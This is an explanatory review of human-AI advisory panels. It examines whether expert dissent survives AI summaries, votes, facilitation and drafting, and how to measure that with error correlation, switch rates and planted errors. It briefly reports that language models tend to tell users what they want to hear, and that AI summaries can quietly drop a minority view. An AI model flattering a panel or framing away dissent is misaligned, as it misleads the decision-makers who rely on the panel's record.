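# Human-AI advisory panels: whether expert dissent survives or gives way to the model's view

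## What a human-AI advisory panel is and how it can lose disagreement

An advisory panel is a group of experts who advise a decision-maker. Ministers, drug regulators, hospital managers, company boards and research funders rely on such panels. In a human-AI advisory panel, or hybrid panel for short, an AI model supplies judgments, runs the discussion or writes the text. The model is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents.

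Hybrid panels already exist, though most use AI modestly. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises government departments' impact assessments for new rules, uses AI tools for minutes, searches through hundreds of its past opinions and first drafts of routine documents. Robinson (2026), the chair of another British committee, listed further possible uses in the ethical review of animal research in *Generative AI in animals in science*, including a first weighing of harms against benefits and facilitating debate, but was careful not to endorse any of them. The United Arab Emirates went further and announced an advisory cabinet seat for an AI system.

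What such arrangements put at risk is dissent: an expert's reasoned judgment that differs from the majority's or the model's.

### Why the decision-maker needs the disagreement

Official rules for panels give dissent a good deal of protection. Under the UK's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), the chair must make sure that members explore any significant divergence of opinion and that the minutes accurately reflect any they cannot reconcile. Committees should still aim for consensus, but if they don't reach it, the record should contain the majority and minority positions with the reasons for each. This record is especially important because, under the code, members should support the committee's position once it has been conveyed. An objection missing from the report therefore has few other ways to reach the minister.

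The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, relies on open votes. Under its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), members should vote simultaneously, so that early votes cannot sway later ones. Each name and vote then goes on the public record, and members may explain their votes afterwards. The committee only recommends, and the agency sometimes decides against its advice. In 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although a committee had voted against it (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). Peter Stein, then head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, defended voting, arguing that a member who votes yes or no has to explain why.

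A panel's explanation is often more useful than its vote count. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). An official who learned only that "the panel recommends" would mistake a contested judgment for a settled one. Two months later another panel backed a blood test for many cancers at once, but its members said the test should not replace the screening that medical guidelines recommend (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers' backing*). Without that qualification, the endorsement could lead patients to skip a mammogram.

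### One objection and five roles for the model

Suppose a regulator asks ten experts whether to approve a new pill for heart failure. In the six-month main trial, the drug kept patients out of hospital, but a few developed raised liver enzymes, a possible early sign of liver damage. Nine of the experts lean towards approval. The tenth, a liver specialist, thinks six months is too short to tell whether any damage becomes serious, and she wants to wait for twelve-month data.

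Part of her objection is a factual estimate of how often severe injury would follow. The rest is a value choice, meaning a decision about what matters and how much, which facts alone cannot settle. Here, the choice is how many cases of liver failure to accept in order to avoid a given number of hospital stays.

The model might serve as a private assistant to each member. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, in which a language model messaged each member of a three-person group separately. On the drug panel, all ten experts might give the same 400-page file to the same model the night before the meeting. The model's summary describes the enzyme rises as mild and reversible. Two members who would otherwise have come across the liver tables never open them. The specialist, after a short exchange with her own assistant,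 decides her objection is too small to raise, so it never reaches the meeting or its minutes.

A panel can also get a separate judgment from the model by giving it the same questions it gives the experts. Speed and Metwally (2025) did this with Google's Gemini in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*. (A Delphi study is a survey in which experts give structured, anonymous answers, usually over several rounds.) Six sleep specialists and the model rated the same 20 statements about insomnia without seeing each other's answers, and on 19 the model's rating fell on the same side as the panel's majority. The exception was about a newer class of sleeping pill. The specialists gave it mixed ratings and worried about long-term data, while Gemini's answer was an unqualified endorsement based on short-term results. The liver specialist on the drug panel has nearly the same disagreement. There, the model's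 "approve" might be averaged with the experts' scores, giving her low score slightly less weight, or the chair might cite it as outside confirmation, although it rests on the same published trials that the other nine have read.

When the model is a seated adviser, it takes part in the discussion. *An Innovative Hybrid Soft Consensus Framework Leveraging Generative Large Language Models*, by Cabrerizo, Bernabé-Moreno and colleagues, proposes a procedure in which experts and models score the options, discuss them, and score them again until agreement reaches a required level or a fixed number of rounds has passed. A moderator is meant to ensure that the group considers all perspectives, but the stopping rule measures agreement without accounting for why people changed their scores. When the liver specialist speaks up, the model cites four trials of related drugs with no liver failures. Nobody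 checks how long the trials ran, which was six months at most, and in the third round she raises her score so that the meeting can end.

A facilitator steers a discussion without being asked for its own judgment. The AI facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and offered an alternative when the group seemed to agree too early. These steps could keep the specialist's point from being lost, but a facilitator also chooses what goes into a summary. If the summary lists her worry under "monitoring after approval", the group will discuss how to monitor patients and may never return to the question of whether to wait.

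Last, the model may draft the report. Suppose the specialist has held out and the vote is nine to one. The draft states that the panel considered liver safety and supports approval with routine monitoring. That wording is defensible, and the tired members correct only the punctuation. Learning for Sustainability's *AI and the authority of the first synthesis*, a practitioner's blog post, describes how an AI-assisted draft can shape what a group notices and questions. The Regulatory Policy Committee had a related difficulty with its own drafting prompt. A severe setting produced unhelpful objections to everything, a lenient one missed gaps in the analysis, and the useful range between them was narrow. On the drug panel, a lenient setting could leave out the specialist's reasons without anyone having decided to do so.

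### Three failures

Homogenization is a loss of variety among judgments because the judges used the same or similar models. A panel is worth more than its best member partly because its members make different mistakes. That depends on independence, meaning that each member forms a judgment without seeing the others'. If ten experts read the same summary, all ten can repeat an error in it. Statisticians describe this problem using error correlation, which measures how far two judges err on the same cases in the same direction, on a scale from -1 to 1. A higher correlation lowers the effective number of opinions, which is the number of fully independent judges the group is equivalent to. Ten experts who share one model's blind spot may be equivalent to only two or three independent judges.

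All-AI groups show an extreme form of this. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three copies of the same model deliberated and agreed on an answer, which was no more accurate than a simple average of that model's independent answers. Human experts bring their own knowledge, so the finding applies to them only to the extent that they repeat what the model told them.

A hidden value choice is a value judgment that looks like a finding when it reaches the decision-maker. For example, "the benefits outweigh the risks" reads like a trial result, but it depends on someone's view of how bad liver failure is. Under the UK code, committees should separate options that rest on different readings of the evidence from options that involve social, ethical or economic considerations. A fluent draft can merge the two in a single sentence. Choosing how critical a drafting tool should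 be is also a value choice, because the setting determines how much doubt is enough to mention.

Accountability is unclear when nobody can tell who made a judgment, or when everybody involved can point to someone else. It is hard to say who decided that the enzyme rises were "mild and reversible", because the members relied on the summary, the chair relied on the members, and a secretary wrote the prompt. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported mounting concern that AI could make decisions by US agencies harder to explain and defend. A provenance record, which logs who or what produced each judgment and passage, and when, would let the regulator trace the phrase but would not by itself make anybody answerable for it.

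### How experts come to give way

Three habits of mind cause much of the loss of disagreement, and they are easy to confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The specialist reads "mild and reversible" and doesn't open the tables. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a later judgment close to a figure or answer seen first, and it can affect even an expert who checks. The specialist might have put the risk of severe injury at one in a thousand if she had worked alone, but after seeing the model's one in ten thousand, she settles on one in five thousand. Conformity is agreement with others because of their number or standing, not their reasons. The specialist has read the tables and still believes that the panel should wait, but she votes yes.

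Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people assume that the others are probably right, from normative conformity, in which they want to avoid the social disapproval they would face for standing apart. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, cite Solomon Asch's classic experiment, in which people went along with a unanimous and plainly wrong group in 37% of trials on average. In their own study, they gave 348 online participants advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each correct 70% of the time, on tasks such as predicting a stranger's income. When the advisers agreed strongly, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. The participants were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks. A liver specialist judging liver data should be harder to sway, although,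 unlike the participants, she also has colleagues in the room whom she will meet again.

### When agreement is the right result

Agreement is not a bad sign in itself. Suppose the model finds an annex everyone had missed, with twelve-month results for 300 patients whose enzymes all returned to normal. The specialist reads the annex, checks the numbers and changes her vote. This is warranted convergence, a movement towards agreement that the evidence justifies. The vote is now ten to nil, the same as if she had given in from fatigue.

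To tell the two apart, one has to know what changed her mind, including whether she can name the evidence and whether it would have persuaded her if a junior colleague had found it. A harder test, which requires many cases, is whether experts move towards the model as readily when it is wrong. Córdova and colleagues could check the outcome because their task, choosing the best of three job candidates, had a correct answer. With AI facilitation, the share of groups that agreed unanimously on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, and messages signalling agreement rose by roughly 60%, so more agreement went with better decisions. A drug panel has no known correct answer to check against on the day of the vote, and counting every lost objection as damage would penalise a panel whose members had learned something.

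### The case for the model, and against it

All-human panels lose objections too. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) describes the pressures on human experts who advise elected assemblies: colleagues expect solidarity, interest groups pay for convenient views, and specialists avoid commenting outside their fields. A language model draws on far more text than any person could read, is available at any hour, and has no career to protect. *Automating AI Expert Consensus* (Bell, Longshore and Madachy, 2025) explores partly or fully automated consensus methods because gathering experts takes so much time and coordination.

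The model's lack of fear may be its most useful property for dissent. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system that lets a junior member send an objection privately. The AI rewords the objection and presents it to the group as its own counterargument, so senior members must address it without knowing who raised it. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member, worked with and without AI counterarguments. Members were more satisfied when the AI gave counterarguments, especially those in the minority. However, a junior expert may leave a meeting more satisfied without having changed its result.

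But a model without ambitions is still not neutral. Špecián himself stresses that an adviser must select, rank and frame, and that a model does so using values from its training that users cannot easily inspect. Robinson warned that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is a problem on a panel whose chair wants to finish quickly. Models are also weak on knowledge outside the published literature. In the insomnia study, the human specialists argued from experience and practical constraints, and Gemini did not.

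How much that gap matters may depend on what information the model has. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) had 81 teams solve a problem whose clues were divided among the members. Teams made more accurate decisions than all-human teams when their AI member had all the relevant information, but did no better when it had only part of it. A regulator convenes experts because some of what they know is not in the file, so a drug panel will often resemble the teams with the partly informed AI.

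### Where the evidence comes from

Very little of this evidence comes from standing advisory bodies. Zercher and colleagues note that research has concentrated on individuals working with AI, and that the few studies of whole teams conflict. For example, Córdova and colleagues measured gains from facilitation, but Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, reported an experiment with 281 groups in which neither a human nor an AI facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. Speed and Metwally recruited real specialists, which brings their study closer to a working panel. However, the specialists were not advising a regulator, a single facilitator judged how well the answers matched, and the work came from Google, which makes the model.

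The Regulatory Policy Committee is a real standing body, but its account describes how staff use the tools and doesn't measure what happens to dissent. This could be measured, since *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* uses verbatim transcripts of FDA committee meetings to study how discussion changed after the agency moved from sequential to simultaneous voting in 2007. There are few comparable studies of panels that use an AI model, so most of the evidence comes from diagnosis trials, forecasting, simulations, and experiments on strangers who meet once, have no reputation to protect within the group and never have to defend their advice to a minister.

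## Measuring whether dissent survived

To tell whether members agreed with the AI for good reasons or just deferred to it, a panel needs four records for each question: each member's private judgment before seeing any AI output, the output, the member's judgment afterwards, and the relevant text of the report. Members should give a sentence of reasons with each judgment, because a changed number doesn't show whether they changed it in response to new evidence.

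The first record, of each member's view before seeing the model's advice, is the easiest to skip, and nobody can reconstruct it later. If members see the advice from the start, one who ends up agreeing with the model may have deferred to it or held that view all along. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on when people rightly rely on AI advice, and in 20 of them participants decided alone, saw the advice and then decided again. The second record has to cover every output that members saw, which means ten outputs if ten experts each consulted a private assistant.

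The third record should have a private and a public part. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes a procedure in which each AI agent in a group gives two answers per round, a public one and one the group never sees. A human panel can do the same by adding a confidential ballot to the open vote. The ballot would identify the liver specialist who votes yes but still wants to wait as a dissenter who conformed, when she would otherwise appear to have been persuaded by the evidence.

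For the fourth record, someone has to compare the report with the judgments behind it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries of 1,000 opinions from the US public on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. It scored how well each summary represented individual opinions, and with every model the scores were lower for people who considered their own view a minority one. On a panel of ten, the secretary can ask each dissenter whether the draft states her position and reasons.

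### Accuracy and spread

Suppose a panel has to estimate the probability of an event. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Expert i gives the probability xᵢ, and the panel's answer is the mean of these, m. Each expert's error has two parts, the distance from the expert to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

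(xᵢ − y)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average over all the experts. The middle term disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. The average of (xᵢ − m)² is the variance of the judgments, a measure of how far they spread. Rearranged, the equation becomes

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance

This holds exactly for any set of numbers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI forecasts of yes/no events and credits it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds when some experts count for more than others, as long as every average uses the same weights.

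For example, five members of the drug panel estimate the probability that the regulator will have to add a liver warning to the label within two years. Their estimates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80. A model then gives an estimate of 0.30, and each expert's estimate moves halfway towards that figure.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 |
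| Mean | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Variance | 0.068 | 0.017 |
| If the warning comes: group's squared error | 0.36 | 0.4225 |
| If the warning comes: average individual squared error | 0.428 | 0.4395 |
| If no warning comes: group's squared error | 0.16 | 0.1225 |
| If no warning comes: average individual squared error | 0.228 | 0.1395 |

The variance falls by three quarters in either case, since halving every distance divides its square by four. The group's error rises if the warning comes and falls if it doesn't. A panel therefore has to measure both accuracy and spread. If it tracked only its accuracy, it could miss the loss of dissent, and if it tracked only the spread, it couldn't tell whether the model had helped.

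Moving halfway is a realistic assumption. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier figure 0.55. For single judgments, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance an expert moved divided by the distance to the advice:

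weight of advice = (judgment after − judgment before) / (advice − judgment before)

A value of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it. Four of the five experts in the example score 0.5. The third has no score because she already agreed with the model and the formula divides zero by zero. A high weight is not always a fault. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway toward the advice is generally rational if it is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, though people typically move only about 30% of the way.

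Individual accuracy is an unsafe substitute for group accuracy, because members can improve on average while the group gets worse. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the identity before and after people influence one another, so the change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. Suppose the model had said 0.36 and the warning came. The mean would have moved from 0.40 to 0.38, raising the group's error from 0.36 to 0.3844. But the average member's error would have fallen from 0.428 to 0.4014, because the members with the lowest estimates raised them a lot. Most members could conclude from their own scores that the model had helped, even though the advice to the regulator had got worse.

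### Spread that is only noise

Spreading forecasts more widely around the same mean doesn't change the group's error, so the identity gives no reason to maximise disagreement, even though it subtracts variance. If all five experts had said 0.40, the group's error would be the same as with the original spread, 0.36 if the warning comes. The spread adds 0.068 to the average individual error, and the formula then subtracts the same amount. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to well-known arguments for diversity, pointing out that a group can have a high variance only if its average individual error is at least as high. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) concludes that the identity guarantees only that the group's error never exceeds its members' average error, which still allows most members to beat the group.

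In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) distinguishes the spread of forecasts from the correlation between their errors, and cites forecasting data in which wider spread went with larger group errors. In his own test, a statistical method learned how to combine 15 models' forecasts. The size of the weight it gave a model rose as that model's errors resembled the others' less, and had little relation to the model's individual accuracy.

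Some of the spread in a panel's estimates is bound to be noise. An expert who reads the same file twice, three weeks apart, may answer 0.60 and then 0.45 with no new information. A panel can estimate this noise by repeating a few cases unannounced. If members differ from their own earlier answers nearly as much as they differ from one another, a model that narrows the spread may be removing little of value. Members' reasons also help separate dissent from noise, for example by showing whether an estimate of 0.80 rests on the liver tables or on a misreading of the scale.

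### How many opinions the panel is worth

The variance identity describes one question at a time. Over many questions, a panel can ask whether its members make the same mistakes, which is what error correlation measures. Suppose that n judges have errors that average zero over many cases, that all these errors have the same variance s², and that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of the panel's mean error is then

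(1/n²) × [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] = s² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The first term in the square brackets comes from the n judges' own variances. The second comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each of which adds r s² because their errors go together. If the judges were fully independent, k of them would give a variance of s²/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the effective number of opinions:

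k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6 independent judges, and at a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding judges helps less and less because the equivalent number of independent judges, k, can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.5 even a thousand judges are worth fewer than two independent ones.

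AI-only panels come close to these textbook figures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten models that judged which of two answers was better, making them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even unanimous verdicts were weaker evidence than they would be from independent judges, because all nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

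People did better in Kohli's comparison, with simulated human panels equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 opinions across three sets of items. Kohli built these panels by drawing ten answers per item from the pooled responses and treating the people as interchangeable, so the figures are only a rough guide to ten named specialists who trained together. The most useful comparison for a hybrid panel is between k computed from its members' private judgments and k computed from their judgments after seeing the model's view. A fall from the first to the second is direct evidence of homogenization.

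The formula does not detect a mistake that everyone makes to the same degree on every case, because correlation measures how errors vary around each judge's own average. If ten experts all underestimate liver risk by the same ten points, their remaining errors can still be uncorrelated, which gives a k of ten even though the panel misleads the regulator each time. The formula also describes a plain average, which weights every expert equally. If eight of ten experts copy one model exactly and the other two work independently, the average correlation over all pairs is 0.62 and k is 1.5. The panel contains three separate opinions, but the average gives the model's opinion eight times the weight of each of the others. The formula does not apply when experts disagree over a value choice, such as how many liver failures to accept, because there is no error to correlate.

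### Who switched, and in which direction

Two rates show whether members changed their minds at the right times. The right-to-wrong rate is the share of judgments that ended up wrong, among those where the expert was right at first and the model was wrong. The wrong-to-right rate is the share that ended up right, among those where the expert was wrong at first and the model was right. A panel that uses its model well has a low right-to-wrong rate and a high wrong-to-right rate. Both rates exclude cases where expert and model agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from those cases.

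The rate at which experts abandon correct judgments to follow the model depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose experts start out right on 150 of 200 judgments, the model is wrong on 30 of those 150, and the experts follow it on 12. That is 6% of all judgments, but 40% of those in which following the model would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Published figures use both kinds of denominator. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts switches only among decisions on which the person and the system first disagreed, while Rosbach and colleagues divide by all AI-assisted judgments.

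Their pathology experiment also shows that switch rates miss the size of a change. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain kind of DNA test. In 560 AI-assisted estimates, experts switched to the model's side of that threshold 67 times, 38 times from right to wrong and 29 times from wrong to right. By that count, the AI did more harm than good. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. A switch from 24% to 26% counts the same as one from 5% to 60%, and a large improvement that doesn't cross the threshold isn't counted. Some of the 67 switches would have happened without AI, because people are not perfectly consistent over two weeks.

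Unlike switch rates, the persistence of minority views can be measured without knowing the correct answer, which a drug panel may not have for years. It is the share of initial dissenters, meaning members who privately disagreed with the majority or the model at the start, who still hold that position at a later stage, such as the private ballot, the open vote or the report. Comparing the stages shows where dissent disappears. If three members dissent at the start and on the private ballot but only one does in the open vote, the problem lies in the meeting. If all three dissent openly but the report mentions none of them, the problem lies in the drafting.

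The cut-off can change the result here too. In the five-expert example, two members began above 0.5 and only one stayed above it after seeing the model's view, so half the minority survived. With a cut-off of 0.4, both survived, although the most worried member dropped from 0.80 to 0.55. A panel should fix its cut-off before it sees the data and report the experts' estimates along with the count of survivors. It also shouldn't aim for 100% survival, since some convergence is warranted.

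Where the correct answer is known, an evaluator can measure how often a wrong majority overrode a correct minority. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) did this for groups of AI agents working through medical questions, and found such suppression in 728 of 15,601 audits, or 4.7%. The rate ranged from 2.6% to 6.4% across six sets of questions. The 4.7% rate is more serious if few of those discussions had a correct minority to begin with. The audit left out one system that only counted votes, because it wrote no explanation from which a minority's reasons could be missing. Similarly, if a panel reports only a vote tally, readers may be able to see that somebody disagreed, but they can't check what happened to the argument.

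### Planting errors on purpose

Ordinary records show how often experts agreed with a wrong model, but not whether the model influenced them, since difficult cases mislead both people and models. A planted-error test checks for this influence by deliberately putting errors in the model's advice. The organiser collects cases with known answers, prepares correct AI advice for each, and then changes some of it in ways that matter, for example by describing a six-month trial as a twelve-month one. The organiser randomly assigns experts to see the correct advice, see the altered advice or work without AI, compares the three groups on the same cases, and tells everyone about the errors afterwards.

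Studies often leave out the group without AI, which makes the harm from wrong advice look larger than it is. Suppose members are right 60% of the time alone, 80% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. A study with only the last two groups finds a gap of 35 points. But compared with working alone, 20 of those points are a gain from correct advice and only 15 are a loss from wrong advice. A panel deciding whether to use a model needs both numbers and an estimate of how often the model is wrong. With these made-up figures, the model improves accuracy overall if it is wrong in fewer than four out of seven cases.

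The best-known results don't show how well the same experts would have done with no suggestion from the model. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures show that experience protects people only in part against wrong suggestions.

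Trials with language models have the same gap. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave its comparison group error-free AI advice. A follow-up with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave both groups AI recommendations and planted errors in three of six cases. That design can test whether a warning helps doctors who use AI, but not whether they would be better off without AI.

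Planted errors also have a weakness because somebody has to invent them. Anyone who opens the file can easily spot a changed trial length, but a real model's mistake may agree with most of the published literature, and experts who share that background may miss it for the same reason the model made it. If half the advice is wrong, members soon become suspicious, and if only one case in fifty is wrong, the test needs a great many cases. The planted errors should include omissions, since a summary that leaves out the liver tables contains no false sentence to catch.

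### Why a small panel needs many cases

Even the group's accuracy reveals little on a single question. In the five-expert example, moving towards the model would improve accuracy on average if the true chance of a warning was below 37.5%, the midpoint between the old and new means, and reduce it if the chance was higher. Whether or not a warning comes, the outcome doesn't show which side of 37.5% the true chance was on.

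Rates have the same problem. If experts were right and the model wrong on 20 occasions, and the experts switched to the model's answer on four, the right-to-wrong rate is 20%. The usual 95% range runs from about 8% to 42%, which covers both a healthy panel and a badly compromised one. With 40 switches in 200 occasions, the range narrows to between 15% and 26%. Correlations are even less stable. Over 20 cases, a measured correlation of 0.2 between two experts is compatible with a true value from about −0.27 to 0.59. Averaging over all the pairs on a panel makes the estimate somewhat more stable, but the gain is limited because every pair judged the same 20 cases. Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized only at about 200 to 300 items.

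Collecting more votes on each case doesn't make up for having too few cases. If a panel of ten decides 20 cases, it is safer to analyse the results as 20 observations, one per case, than as 200 separate votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows with AI judges that counting each vote separately makes results look more certain than they are, because votes on the same case tend to be right or wrong together.

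Few advisory panels decide 200 comparable questions in a decade, and the outcomes are often known only after the members have left. A regulator could pool records from several panels, or have members work through old files whose outcomes are known. But those outcomes may be in the model's training data. Douven found that ten large commercial models together beat five small ones by 35.8% on a mixed set of forecasting questions, but by only 8.9% on questions that were settled after all the models' training had ended. If a panel rehearses on drug approvals from 2019, its model may have been trained on reports of which drugs later needed a liver warning. Experts who defer to it would look wise, but their switch rates would be a poor guide to how they would fare with a new drug. Test cases therefore have to date from after the model's training data ends, or come from files that were never public.

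## Choosing the experts and the models

A convenor can now give a language model a seat or a vote on an advisory panel. The model adds to the panel to the extent that it is right where the experts are wrong. The convenor therefore needs to know both how accurate the model is and whether its mistakes overlap with the experts'.

### Physicians and models on the same cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, measured both doctors and models on 2,133 written patient cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Each case came with an answer supplied by its author and checked by licensed doctors. The platform's 40,762 diagnoses for these cases came from 3,669 physicians, most still in training, and each was a single disease or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases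 to five models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses in order.

Doctors write the same disease in many ways, so a program first matched every answer to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms. Each diagnosis then earned points from every list that included it: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The program multiplied the points from each list by a weight for whoever had written it, then ranked the diagnoses by their total points. Suppose one physician lists pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, another lists heart failure and then pulmonary embolism, and a model lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism. With equal weights, pulmonary embolism ranks first with 2 points even though only one member put it first, followed by pneumonia with 1.5 and heart failure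 with 1.

The researchers set the weights on one fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the other four fifths. A correct answer raised a judge's weight by more when the rest of the group was wrong. In a group of five, a judge gained 0.8 for being the only one who was right and nothing when everyone was right. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had judged only a few cases. With equal weights, mixed groups still generally beat individual physicians and models.

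Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, and the five combined outperformed 85% of physicians, but adding a single physician still improved every model. Adding a model also improved groups of physicians, and even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. When a group had one seat left to fill, adding either of the two best models raised accuracy more than adding another physician.

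The mixed groups did best because physicians and models made different mistakes, as the overlap in their misses shows.

| Who left out the correct diagnosis | Share of all cases | Who listed it | Share of the missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| One model | 34–54% | Five physicians combined | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | One model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians combined | 22% | One model | 17–32% |

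The ranges cover the five models. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely than two models to name the same wrong disease. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers were spread across many diagnoses while correct ones added up. A drug panel that votes yes or no loses this advantage because members who are wrong about a drug all give the same answer. The panel gains only if its members are wrong about different drugs.

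Each physician in this study answered alone and a calculation combined the lists afterwards, so nobody could defer to a model or talk a colleague out of a correct diagnosis. The result therefore shows how much a panel could gain by including both physicians and models, but discussion could reduce that gain. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound for clinical practice. All five models date from 2023 or early 2024.

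### When the model is much better

A forecasting tournament had the opposite result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and models, while fundraising was still open, which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a site where the public funds new products. The human judges were 346 managers, whose choices between pairs of projects the researchers merged into one ranking, and three investors with business-school training, who each ranked all 30. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual one, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. Combining the two gave a score of 0.67, lower than the model's alone.

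The design gave the people little chance to contribute anything of their own, because everyone worked from summaries of about 500 words that another model had written, without the conversations and site visits an investor might normally rely on. The sample was also small, and the gap between the best model and the best investor fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

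The researchers also learned which model was best only after seeing the results, but a convenor has to choose beforehand. When they repeated the test on 26 other projects, the two rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.54, so a model's performance in one round only moderately predicted its performance in the next. Which humans looked best depended on the measure. The managers' merged ranking scored only 0.19, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that actually raised the most. The best investor's top five raised 50%. A funder looking for a few outstanding projects might therefore want different advisers from one who needs all the projects ranked.

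A little algebra shows how a weaker judge can help in one study and do harm in another. Suppose judge A's errors average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of a. Judge B's errors also average zero but have a larger typical size, b, and the error correlation between the two is r. The variance of the error in their plain average is

(a² + b² + 2rab) / 4

Adding B helps if this is smaller than a², the variance of A's error alone. Writing q for b/a, which is how many times larger B's errors are, the condition becomes

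q² + 2rq < 3

If their errors are uncorrelated, B can be up to 1.73 times as far off as A and still improve the average. The limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.11 at 0.8. A mediocre expert whose mistakes differ from the model's can therefore be a better addition than a good one who repeats the model's mistakes. This condition applies to averages of numerical estimates. The medical and venture studies combined rankings, so it explains their results only by analogy.

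Earlier experiments had mostly discouraging results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

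In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, included in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task but worse than the AI alone on another. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

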